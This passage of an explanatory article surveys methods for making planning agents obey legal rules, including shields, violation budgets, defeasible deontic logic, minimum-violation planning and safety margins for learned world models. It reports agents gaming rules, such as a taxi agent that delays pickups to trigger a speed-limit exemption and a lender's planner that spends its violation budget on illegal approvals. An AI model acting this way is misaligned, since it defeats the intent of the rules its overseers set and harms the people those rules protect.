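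Pruning saves a lot of computation, but the search may stop too early. A search one step deep would find nothing wrong with queueing an unchecked application. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports how limited look-ahead affects shields. In one simulation, the agent chooses between two roads, the more rewarding of which is dangerous, and follows its choice for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, 40.1% of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead or more, 0.0% were unsafe. For the lender's notice rule, a search may have to look a month ahead.

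Another approach is to compute one good plan that satisfies the formula. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) does this for a vehicle that must reach a goal without entering any obstacle. It uses a model checker, a program that exhaustively searches a model for violations of a formula, to test the claim that no path obeys the rule. If a legal path exists, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. A numerical solver then finds accelerations that make the vehicle follow this path with little effort while keeping a minimum safety margin. The margin measures how far a trajectory is from breaking the rule. For the lender, a notice that arrives on day 26 would have a margin of four days. Because the method produces a single plan rather than a list of permitted actions, the planner has to solve the problem again whenever an applicant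 does something it did not predict.

A planner can also have a separate program check whether its plans are legal. *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (Hayashi, Taheri et al., 2025) builds on the earlier design in which a planner submits its top-ranked plans to a legal checker one after another. The paper makes the checker an independent module, so specialists in one country's law can write it without changing the planner. In one test, the planner has chosen some personal data to send to a server outside the EU. Just after it loads the data, a user withdraws permission for one item to leave the EU. The checker rejects the rest of the plan, and the planner switches to other data.

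In the simplest version of this test, the checker queried the planner each time it needed a fact, and the modules interacted 41,069 times. In a second version, the checker kept its own copy of the facts that its rules depend on, and the planner sent only changes to those facts. The modules then interacted 47 times, and computing time fell from 3.4 to 0.8 seconds.

A checker that only accepts or rejects finished plans does little to guide the search. The planner in these experiments generated at most 16 plans, so if the 16 lowest-cost plans had all been illegal, it would have missed a legal seventeenth. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that consulting the checker during planning could improve this. Because their checker judges actions one at a time, it could enforce the identity rule only if its database recorded "identity checked" as a current fact. In a shield, the automaton keeps track of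 such facts.

### When every action carries some risk

Suppose a lender must send the applicant a notice once an application is complete, whatever it decides. The post loses one letter in 10,000, and a lost notice counts as a violation. Not sending the notice is certain to cause a violation, but sending it also carries a small risk of one. If the probability of a violation must be zero, the software marks even the first state as unsafe, and the shield has no action to permit. Even when a risk-free action exists, a classical shield may block most of the others because, as Heck and colleagues point out, it rejects any action with even a tiny probability of leading to a violation.

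Designers can allow a small probability of violating the formula, say up to 1%. The planner then needs a probabilistic world model, usually a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields for such models. A common design blocks any action that is much riskier than the safest one available.

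Heck and colleagues show that these step-by-step comparisons guarantee nothing about the whole trajectory. If a planner considers two shortcuts in one application, each with a 0.6% risk of a violation, a shield that tests each step against a 1% limit allows both, even though the total risk is about 1.2%. In a simulated power-management task with a 1% limit, a shield of this type blocked nothing and left the agent with a 47.9% probability of failure. A new shield that accounted for the agent's history kept the probability to 1%.

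Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep track of the risk with a *violation budget*. The shield starts with, say, 1% and divides it among the possible next states so that the average stays within what is left. If an action leads to an easy case nine times in ten and to a difficult one otherwise, the shield could allow a 0.5% risk in the easy case and 5.5% in the difficult one, since $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 5.5 = 1$. They prove that every policy the shield permits respects the overall limit. When the probabilities come from data, they plan for the worst values that the data leave plausible. With too few data, no shield can meet the limit. Brorholt and colleagues provide a fallback for states where no action is safe enough: their shield then permits the actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one. (Minimum-violation planning applies a similar idea to rules that conflict.)

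Any limit between 0 and 1 creates a further problem, which Heck and colleagues prove with a small example. In a version for the lender, half of all applicants send a passport, half send a driving licence, and the limit is an unrealistically high 50%. A policy that skips the check for only one type of document stays within the limit, but a policy that skips it for both does not. The shield assesses one applicant at a time, so if it allows the agent to skip the check for passports, it must forbid skipping it for licences. It then blocks the policy that skips the check only for licences, even though that policy is within the limit. In this example, no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every policy that meets it, so someone has to decide which applicants the permitted violations will fall on.

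### A budget for breaking the law

A *constrained Markov decision process* limits the average number of violations. In the notation used earlier for gains and violations, the planner looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[V(\tau)] \le d.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and $d$ is the budget. In the two plans from the beginning, checking identity first earns 900 dollars and approving at once earns 1,400. Let each episode be one application, and set $d = 0.01$. The best policy then approves at once with probability 0.01 and checks identity first otherwise. Its expected number of violations is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01$, exactly the budget, and its expected gain is $0.01 \times 1{,}400 + 0.99 \times 900 = 905$ dollars. With 50,000 applications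 a year, the lender makes about 500 illegal approvals and earns an extra 250,000 dollars. The planner has solved the problem correctly, since the optimal policy uses the whole budget.

If an episode can contain several violations, the same budget also allows a policy that breaks the law 100 times in one episode out of 10,000. Only $d = 0$ restores the hard constraint, because then every trajectory with a violation must have zero probability. Lagrangian training methods turn the budget into a penalty and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that these methods often work well in practice but can't guarantee safety at any given time.

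A statute that forbids approval without an identity check doesn't exempt 1% of applicants, so each of the 500 approvals is a violation. The lender can't defend any of them by showing that its agent stayed within its violation budget. The budget may even count against the lender, since it shows that somebody expected violations and accepted them. It could help where the law requires only reasonable procedures, if the lender can explain why a lower figure was not achievable.

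The probability alone also doesn't show a difference that a court would probably care about. Suppose one lender skips every hundredth check to save time, while another checks everybody but uses a service that wrongly confirms one applicant in a hundred. Both approve 1% of applicants without having established who they are. A designer can distinguish these cases by splitting the rule in two. The first part forbids the agent to approve an applicant before the service reports success. It is a hard constraint with no tolerance, because it concerns only the agent's own actions. The second part limits the service's error rate, which the agent doesn't control. The same split helps with the lost letters. The agent can always follow the rule "Post the notice by day 27", although the statute determines whether posting is enough.

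## What happens when rules conflict, allow exceptions or have already been broken?

A car is on a narrow road, with a solid line on its left and parked vehicles on its right. An ambulance comes up behind it with its siren on, and the car can only make room by crossing the line. Suppose the car's planner has two hard constraints, a line rule and an ambulance rule:

$$G\,\neg\,\text{cross line} \qquad\qquad G(\text{ambulance behind} \rightarrow F_{[0,10]}\,\text{way clear})$$

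The car can make room for the ambulance only by crossing the line, so it must break either the ambulance rule or the line rule. Stopping doesn't help, because a stationary car also blocks the ambulance. No trajectory satisfies both formulas, so the planner has no legal plan and a shield has no action to permit.

The designer could write the exception into the line rule, so that the car may cross if an ambulance is behind it and there is no other room. This works for one exception, but *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) says that listing every combination of rules that might conflict is cumbersome and often intractable. Statutes usually state a general rule and its exceptions separately, and a priority determines which prevails. Defeasible deontic logic works the same way.

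### Rules that can lose

*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* includes an encoding of traffic rules in defeasible deontic logic ("deontic" means "about duties") and lists the logic's five components. *Facts* describe the situation. *Strict rules* have no exceptions. *Defeasible rules* give conclusions that normally follow, unless a stronger applicable rule overrides them. *Defeaters* can block a conclusion but can't establish one. A *superiority relation* determines which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. The operators O, F and P mark an action as obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and forbidding an action is the same as making its omission obligatory.

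The ambulance case needs two facts, "ambulance behind" and "no room on the right", and three defeasible rules:

- $r_1$: normally, the car must not cross the line.
- $r_2$: if an ambulance is behind and there is no room on the right, the car must cross the line.
- $r_3$: if there is oncoming traffic, the car must not cross the line.

The designer also states that $r_2$ beats $r_1$ and that $r_3$ beats $r_2$. The verdict follows in five steps:

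1. Rule $r_1$ has no conditions, so it applies and supports "must not cross".
2. Both conditions of $r_2$ are among the facts, so it applies and supports "must cross".
3. Nothing in the facts mentions oncoming traffic, so $r_3$ does not apply.
4. The two applicable rules conflict, and $r_2$ beats $r_1$.
5. No other applicable rule opposes $r_2$, so the car must cross the line.

If a van now approaches from the other direction, $r_3$ applies, overrides $r_2$, and restores the ban. Exceptions to exceptions work this way because a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion, which is impossible in classical logic. If the law only *permits* the car to cross, the designer replaces $r_2$ with a defeater, which lifts the ban without creating a duty to cross.

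If the designer forgets to rank $r_1$ and $r_2$, the logic supports neither conclusion. Standard deontic logic, the oldest formal system for duties, handles such conflicts much worse, because two contradictory duties make everything obligatory. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) illustrates this with Plato's dilemma, in which a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a sick child to hospital.

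Legal rules also need definitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A program can recognise the permission as an exception only if it has a rule that turning right *counts as* proceeding. It also needs a rule defining "safe", for example that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

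### Duties that begin with a breach

An exception cancels a duty, whereas a contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has broken one. Hatschka and colleagues explain the difference with three rules for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a green fence has done nothing wrong. An inland owner who puts up a white fence has still broken the first rule, and following the second only partly makes up for that.

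The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the classic puzzle about such duties in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. The four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Write $h$ for "he helps" and $t$ for "he tells them". In standard deontic logic the natural translation is

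$$O(h), \qquad O(h \rightarrow t), \qquad \neg h \rightarrow O(\neg t), \qquad \neg h.$$

The first two formulas imply $O(t)$, and the last two imply $O(\neg t)$, so he both ought and ought not to tell them. Changing the second formula to $h \rightarrow O(t)$ removes the contradiction but makes that formula redundant, because it follows from $\neg h$ alone. Changing the third to $O(\neg h \rightarrow \neg t)$ makes it redundant too, because it follows from $O(h)$. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses a theorem prover to test rival translations of a contrary-to-duty problem for consistency and independence. Only one translation was consistent and also represented every conditional carefully.

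Hard constraints in temporal logic have a similar problem. Suppose a lender that breaks the identity rule must freeze the payment within a day and, if it fails, report the loan to the regulator within five days. After the agent approves an unchecked applicant, the formula $G(\text{approve} \rightarrow O\,\text{identity checked})$ is false and stays false whatever the agent does later. (Here $O$ means "once", not "obligatory".) The formula therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that freezes the payment an hour later from one that pays out and deletes the file.

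Adding the duty to freeze as another "always" formula doesn't help. Before a breach, every plan that the identity rule allows also satisfies the new formula, because the new formula's "if" part is never true. After a breach, no plan satisfies both formulas. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) traces the difficulty to the logic of necessity. If "obligatory" means "necessarily true", then "obligatory but not done" is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction.

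The remedy is to keep the duties separate and put them in order. The workshop's *Proceedings* describe defeasible deontic logic as having an operator for compensatory obligations, which logicians often write as $\otimes$:

$$\text{check first} \;\otimes\; \text{freeze within 1 day} \;\otimes\; \text{report within 5 days}$$

Each duty comes into force when the lender breaks the one before it. This gives four possible verdicts:

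| What the agent does | Check first | Freeze | Report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, then approves | kept | not needed | not needed | no breach |
| Approves unchecked, freezes the same day | broken | kept | not needed | breach, repaired |
| Approves unchecked, pays out, reports on day 4 | broken | broken | kept | two breaches, partly repaired |
| Approves unchecked, pays out, reports nothing | broken | broken | broken | breach, unrepaired |

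After a breach, the planner chooses the best row it can still reach. The second row, approving now and freezing later, is still a breach. An agent that read the chain as "check or freeze" would treat that plan as lawful.

### The normative supervisor

A logic of this kind can control an agent that has learned its behaviour by trial and reward. In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced the *normative supervisor*, a program that sits between a learning agent and its actions. At every step it turns the current state into a list of facts, then adds the rules and the constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time. A theorem prover works out which actions the rules forbid, and the agent chooses the one it rates highest from the rest. If the rules forbid every action, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the rule set it would violate and recommends the one that would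 violate the least. Unlike a shield, the supervisor has no world model and does not look ahead.

Neufeld tested the supervisor on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player earns extra points by eating a ghost. The rules never mention this directly. They require Pac-Man to be benevolent, and add that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The theorem prover has to derive the ban. Neufeld also used the prover during training, in a method called *norm-guided reinforcement learning*. The agent keeps one running estimate of future points and another of future violations, and learns to put avoiding violations first. After 9,000 training games, each agent played 1,000 test games:

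| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary learner with supervisor | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0 |
| Norm-guided learner | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided learner with supervisor | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the violations but made the agent play badly. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns a road is private only when it reaches the entrance and has to turn back, when it could have planned another route from the start. The norm-guided learner had learned the rules during training but still broke them fairly often. The two together did best on every measure, except for one ghost that Pac-Man ran into just as it became edible. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, the norm-guided learner went back to eating 0.851 per game, so the exception worked as intended.

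Contrary-to-duty obligations did not work in this design. Suppose an agent must do $a$, or failing that $b$, and could also do $c$. Since it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do $a$ rules out both $b$ and $c$. The agent receives the same punishment for either, so it has no reason to prefer $b$. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) addresses this by training the agent to minimise penalties for violations. Its case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties with a time element.

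Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, extends norm-guided learning to rules whose exceptions are disputed. Stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, supply arguments about when a rule applies. For example, the company argues that a taxi may stop on the road to pick up a customer, and the police reply that this is no excuse when a parking space is nearby. A program determines which arguments stand and gives the agent feedback during training on whether it has broken a rule.

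The agent then chooses in two stages. In one example, the expected reward for a taxi near a waiting customer is 100 if it stops on the road, 80 if it drives to the parking space at 70 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h. Stopping on the road and driving at 70 km/h are violations, so the agent first discards both, then chooses 50 km/h because it has the higher expected reward of the remaining two. In a simulated town with three traffic rules, the trained agent scored 77 out of a possible 79 without any violations.

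In another version of the town, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and late taxis were exempt from the speed limit. There was no penalty for waiting without a passenger, so the agent learned to wait until evening, collect its customer and then drive fast. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. The agent broke no rule, but it brought about the exception itself. Neufeld had already pointed out that an agent counts as fully compliant if it follows the stronger of two conflicting rules, so it has no incentive to avoid such conflicts. If the lender allowed its agent to skip a check in urgent cases, the agent could let files sit until they became urgent.

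### Breaking the least important rule

*Minimum-violation planning* ranks all the rules and looks for the trajectory that violates them least, giving priority to higher-ranked rules. The planner doesn't have to work out which duty prevails. Halder and colleagues use this method for cars only when an ordinary planner has failed to find a trajectory that satisfies every rule.

Their method compares trajectories *lexicographically*, the way a dictionary orders words. The most important rule decides, and the next one matters only if there is a tie. In their main example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. The planner measures how far and for how long a trajectory breaks each rule, then rounds the result to a whole-number grade:

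| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane | Combined number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but fails to return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, fails to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stays in the lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined number is $32 \times \text{collision} + 4 \times \text{lack of progress} + \text{out of lane}$, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total. The worst possible grades are 6 for progress and 3 for the lane, which together add 27, so no amount of lateness or bad lane-keeping can outweigh a collision. Because the grades have a maximum, the designer can calculate weights that make this sum of penalties always preserve the ranking.

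The rounding also prevents a tiny difference on an important rule from outweighing a large difference on a lesser one. Without it, a trajectory that breaks the important rule by 3.005 and the lesser one by 100 would beat a trajectory with violations of 3.006 and 2. But rounding can also reverse the order of two trajectories when the difference on the more important rule did matter. In 10,000 simple test problems, finer grades made such errors much smaller.

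For realistic traffic, Halder and colleagues ranked twelve rules. Making way for an ambulance came third, after the vehicle's physical limits and collisions, and staying in the lane came sixth. With this ranking, a simulated car at a busy junction left its lane to let an ambulance through and then returned. (The paper describes the car as moving to the right, although the printed ambulance rule requires it to move left, so one of the two is probably a slip.)

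Across 1,750 traffic scenarios, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. Where both methods succeeded, their solutions were almost equally good. But the simulated car makes a new plan for every 0.2 seconds of driving, and the planner is too slow to do that on a real road, even with a powerful workstation.

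A strict ranking of duties is not always right. Hatschka and colleagues also describe cases where several lesser duties together matter as much as a greater one. Their method can give three lesser duties a weight of $k$ each and the greater duty a weight of $3k$.

### Penalty points for written policies

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) assigns penalty points for breaking the rules in a written policy. In its simulated town, rolling through a stop sign carries two points, entering a closed road carries three, and speeding carries between one and three, depending on how far the agent exceeds the limit. The person in charge of the agent sets it to emergency or non-emergency mode. In emergency mode, the agent minimises travel time and uses penalty points only to break ties. In non-emergency mode, it minimises penalty points first.

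For one trip, the non-emergency plan took 67 units of time and broke no rules, while the emergency plan took 30 units and had a penalty of 15 points. A separate hard constraint covers rules that protect people, so the car stops for pedestrians and stopped school buses in either mode. An earlier planner without penalties looked for the shortest plan in an emergency and drove on while pedestrians were crossing. Because each rule has a label, the new planner can report which rules a plan breaks and the penalty for each.

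The example also shows how a penalty scale can fail. In one emergency plan, the car drives at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25. Driving at 65 would have incurred the same three-point penalty, since the penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, and would have taken the same time, since the model treats all speeds above 55 alike. The planner's criteria therefore did not favor the lower speed. Tummala and Inclezan use the three-point scale only as an illustration, but under any scale with a maximum, further violations add no penalty once the agent has reached it.

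### May a machine choose to break the law?

The case for allowing a planner to break rules starts with situations where no lawful option exists. According to Halder and colleagues, this can happen to a self-driving car because other drivers break the rules, the rules are too restrictive, or the planner's assumptions are wrong. Refusing to choose doesn't help, since the car will do something anyway. Tummala and Inclezan go further, arguing that some important goals, such as rescuing people, may be achievable only by breaking rules selectively.

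Many legal systems have a defence of *necessity* for people who break a rule to prevent a greater harm. Neufeld's example is a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. A designer can write this defence into the rules as a defeasible exception, so that a machine acting under it isn't breaking the law. But the defence usually requires an imminent danger and no lawful way to avoid it, and it often fails if the person created the danger. The lender's agent would almost never qualify, because it can always leave a loan unapproved and pass the file to an employee.

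Alcaraz opposes assigning violations a finite penalty because a large enough reward could outweigh it. Ranking the avoidance of violations above reward solves this, but Alcaraz also offers a more flexible version with a tolerance margin. When the margin was set to one violation, the taxi took a short cut over the pavement. A regulator should treat such a margin as another budget for breaking the law.

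I would not extend this objection to minimum-violation planning as a whole.

If a strict ranking places law above profit, no amount of profit can justify a violation. The effect depends on which aims the ranking includes. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, making progress ranks above staying in the lane, so an aim of the car's operator outranks a traffic rule.

Someone therefore has to decide the order. Tummala and Inclezan would have specialists in ethics and the relevant field set the penalties. Alcaraz lets stakeholders argue about exceptions, but some of them, such as a taxi company, have an interest in the outcome. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) ranks principles for a car that meets a dog in the road and could hit a tree instead, and justifies the order as matching "legal and ethical intuition". None of these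 rankings comes from a legislature or a court. When a statute settles which of two rules prevails, the designer can encode that priority and cite the source. If no law settles the question, an engineer who ranks two laws is making a legal choice, and a more serious one than choosing a reaction time.

Halder and colleagues propose that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve every deliberate violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A person can hardly review a manoeuvre that starts within a fraction of a second, so the automated system would usually have to do it, and it needs its own ranking of the rules. A lender has days to decide on a loan, so its agent can refer a conflict between two rules to an employee before breaking either.

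## How well do legal constraints hold when the planner relies on a learned world model?

The lender's agent can look up most of its facts in a database, but a robot has to estimate them from camera images and often predicts the results of its actions with a world model learned from data. If an estimate or a prediction is wrong, the planner applies the legal constraint to a false fact. In a robot-arm experiment, Waldner and colleagues measured how often this happens and how much it matters.

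### A robot arm under the law

The arm pushes a 9-centimetre cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide. Every task starts in one of the eight outer cells and ends in the opposite one, so the direct route crosses the forbidden centre. A coloured sign can change the law during an episode. When it turns yellow, the arm must first push the cube to a check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the centre is open. Otherwise the sign turns red and the cube must stay where it is. The team wrote these rules in defeasible deontic logic, along with a rule that a cube in the centre illegally must move to the nearest legal cell.

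The planner receives a camera image and the arm's joint readings, but not the cube's position. The world model converts these inputs into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that represents the scene. The planner then builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three in a row, and the world model predicts the latent state after each one. *Probes*, models trained to read particular facts from a latent state, estimate the cube's position and the sign's colour. The legal reasoner uses these estimates as its atoms to determine which positions are illegal, and the planner cuts off every push that would lead to one. The planner chooses the first remaining plan that reaches the goal or, if none does, the plan that ends closest to it. The arm carries out only the first push of that plan, and the planner starts again with a new image.

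The team compared this pruning agent with three others. The first ignored the law. The second penalised each violation as if it had left the cube 6.7 centimetres, or half a cell, further from the goal. The third used the same pruning method but with the simulator's true positions.

Over 400 episodes, the pruning agent obeyed the law 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as the agent that ignored it. It reached its goal in 66.2% of episodes, while the agent that ignored the law almost always did. The pruning agent usually failed because it had accidentally broken the law, which turned the sign red and froze the cube, rather than because the legal route was longer. Compliance was 93% with true positions, which suggests that the legal reasoning worked and that inaccurate positions caused the violations.

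The pruning agent also responded when the law changed. When the sign forbade the centre, the agent pushed the cube there on 7.4% of the occasions when it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green. In a second experiment, the team added a rule at the third step requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre then in 152 of 400 episodes, and in 112 of those it had been permitted there until the new rule. Under this duty to leave, the agent moved the cube into a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 episodes.

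### False facts

After a push, the cube's estimated position was on average 3.1 centimetres from its true position. A cube in the middle of its cell has about 2.2 centimetres to spare on each side, so an average error can turn a plan that looks legal into a violation. One error in ten was larger than 6.7 centimetres, and one in a hundred was larger than 19 centimetres, which is more than the width of a cell.

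Errors also led the reasoner to find violations that had not happened. It imposed the duty to leave the centre on the pruning agent 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The agent then had to repair a breach it had never committed, and compliance rates do not measure this unnecessary work. Similarly, a lender's agent could freeze the payment of a lawful loan because it missed the identity check in a badly scanned file.

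The team could count these cases because the software logs every legal decision with the rule that applied, the atoms behind it and the verdict. Comparing the log with the simulator's true positions shows whether perception or reasoning caused a failure. The ban on the centre was in force at 841 logged steps, and the cube was actually outside the centre at 766 of them (91.1%). The arm obeyed the duty to stand still under a red sign at all 1,311 steps where it applied, presumably because that duty concerns only the arm's own actions. Outside a simulator the true positions are not available, so an auditor would need a second source, such as another camera. Legal reasoning added little time, at 16.6 milliseconds per decision compared with 12.5 seconds of planning per push, although a real body of law would contain many more rules.

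A safety margin is a simple remedy. When the planner checked its plans as if the cube were 4 centimetres larger on every side, compliance rose from 64.7% to 88.7%. More cubes also reached their goal, because violations turned the sign red less often. But the margin can't grow much further. A cube in a cell beside the centre is at most 4.3 centimetres from the forbidden cell unless it hangs over the edge of the grid, so a margin of 19 centimetres would leave no legal way past.

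### One rule, several readings

"Keep out of the centre cell" sounds as clear as a rule can be. To enforce it, however, an engineer has to decide whether it applies to the cube's midpoint or to every part of the cube, and whether it applies only when the cube is at rest or also on the way. Waldner and colleagues scored the same episodes on this ban alone, under all four combinations:

| Reading of the ban | Agent that ignores the law | Paying agent | Pruning agent |
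|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, at rest | 35.2% | 68.0% | 97.8% |
| Midpoint, whole path | 13.8% | 55.7% | 94.8% |
| Any part, at rest | 13.0% | 49.7% | 83.3% |
| Any part, whole path | 11.3% | 44.8% | 65.5% |

The pruning agent's score varies by 32.3 percentage points across readings. The three agents rank in the same order under every reading, but comparing scores from different readings can reverse that order. The paying agent scores higher under the most lenient reading (68.0%) than the pruning agent does under the strictest (65.5%). If two manufacturers reported compliance rates without their definitions, a regulator could easily prefer the less compliant machine.

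The team rescored finished episodes instead of running new ones, so an agent that planned under a lenient reading might go closer to the centre and do worse on the strict reading than these figures suggest. Waldner and colleagues propose that each rule come with the measurement its drafters had in mind, so that others can check the engineer's choice. They also point out that they noticed the possible readings only when they built the environment, so a legislator might not think of them while drafting.

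### How large should the margin be?

The 4-centimetre margin came from trying different sizes, and nothing guarantees that it will be enough. *Conformal prediction* is a way of choosing a margin with a known failure rate. Suppose an engineer records 99 pushes, measures the prediction error of each, and takes the 90th smallest error as the margin. If the next push is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the margin. In general, with $n$ recorded errors and a tolerated failure probability $\alpha$, the margin is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error.

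This works for any world model, though a bad one produces a wide margin. It requires *exchangeability*, which means the new case and the recorded ones must be as alike as if someone had shuffled them together. It also needs plenty of data. A 99% guarantee takes at least 99 recorded errors, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of errors.

A plan with several steps needs more recorded errors than a single step does. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes the simplest approach, which adds up the failure probabilities of the steps. To keep the total over 20 steps within 5%, each step may have a failure probability of only 0.25%, which requires at least 399 recorded errors. The paper instead uses a method that gives tighter bounds.

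In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) measure the model's error over whole plans instead. For each of 100 practice problems, they generate ten plans that succeed under the model, carry them out on the true system, and record the largest gap between predicted and true states at any step of any plan. Conformal prediction turns these 100 gaps into a margin. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal by that margin. In theory, any plan it finds will work on the true system with the chosen probability. However, the proof uses the largest gap over all plans that are feasible under the model, which the ten sampled plans only approximate.

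The guarantee is an average over problems like the practice ones, so a robot could meet it and still fail every time in one rare type of room. The average also includes problems for which the planner finds no plan. If it finds plans for only half of the problems, all the failures could fall in that half, and a 90% guarantee would allow one plan in five to fail. In the simulations, the returned plans did better than the guarantee required. With the guarantee set at 90%, every plan returned for a small drone with a learned model succeeded, compared with about 55% for a planner without a margin. However, the planner failed to find a plan more often as the margin widened.

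Exchangeability is a demanding assumption for a planner, because a planner chooses which situations it gets into. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails, using a world model of the same type as Waldner and colleagues' and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. They resampled the recordings so that small movements were common in the calibration data and large ones in the test data. In the most extreme case, a bound meant to hold 90% of the time held 55.0% of the time, although the model and the physics were unchanged.

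Weighting each recorded error by how much more common that kind of movement is in the test data than in the recordings brought the figure back to 90.9%. This works only if the recordings include every kind of movement the planner will make. It also reduced the effective sample size from 500 recorded errors to about 73.

A planner may do worse than an ordinary change of circumstances would suggest, because it searches for plans that look good, and a plan may look good because of a false prediction. *World Action Planner* (2026) notes that a video world model can be accurate almost everywhere and still hallucinate a single moment of contact, and that this one error is enough to reverse a comparison between two plans. A violation of a legal constraint could occur entirely within one such mispredicted moment.

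### Looking ahead in a learned model

A margin around the forbidden cell doesn't help a robot that is moving too fast to stop. *Reachability analysis* finds the states from which a violation is unavoidable, much as the shield for the identity rule marked applications already in the queue. The standard version for continuous movement, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives each state a safety value, which is the closest the system would come to failure if it acted as safely as possible from then on. A negative value means failure is certain. If the model and the solution are exact, a filter that blocks every action leading to a negative value prevents failure.

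*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies this analysis in the latent space of a learned world model. A classifier learns to recognise failures that are hard to define by position, and the safety value is computed from futures that the model predicts. In one experiment, the latent state has 544 dimensions, too many for an exact solution, so the safety value is approximate. The filter may still be useful, but because its safety value is approximate and based on the model's predictions, the original guarantee no longer applies to the real system.

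A world model's predictions are least reliable where it has little data. In one example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the predicted robot teleports out of the failure region to a safe state, so the filter detects no danger. One remedy is to treat any latent state as unsafe if an ensemble of predictors disagrees about it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) argues that such signals can miss the errors that matter, and uses observed errors instead. Its filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows, builds a set of plausible deviations, and acts on the worst case in that set. The set grows when recent predictions have been poor. This controls how often errors fall outside the set in the long run, but the first bad prediction may already have led to a violation.

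Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, combine reachability with conformal prediction. They calibrate a bound on the model's error at each step and calculate how these errors could accumulate while the controller corrects for them. This gives a *tube* that should contain the true latent states with a chosen probability throughout the plan. The planner accepts only tubes that stay within the states the classifier labels safe and within the region that the calibration data cover. They also calibrate the classifier, because it can label a violation as safe. The guarantee still assumes that errors during use are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues support this assumption by collecting varied, randomised runs, but Mittal and Gupta's result suggests retesting it whenever the planner changes.

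A safety margin cannot restore information that the latent state has lost. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state. The filter must then treat them alike, so it either blocks a lawful action or allows an unlawful one. Designers can reduce the overlap by training the world model to predict safety labels, or by adding a separate encoder trained on those labels. For a legal constraint, the labels would have to reflect the distinctions the law makes, such as whether the lights on a bus are flashing.

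### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's self-driving cars have repeatedly broken a Texas law that requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. The core of the rule can be written as $G(\text{signals active} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{pass bus})$.

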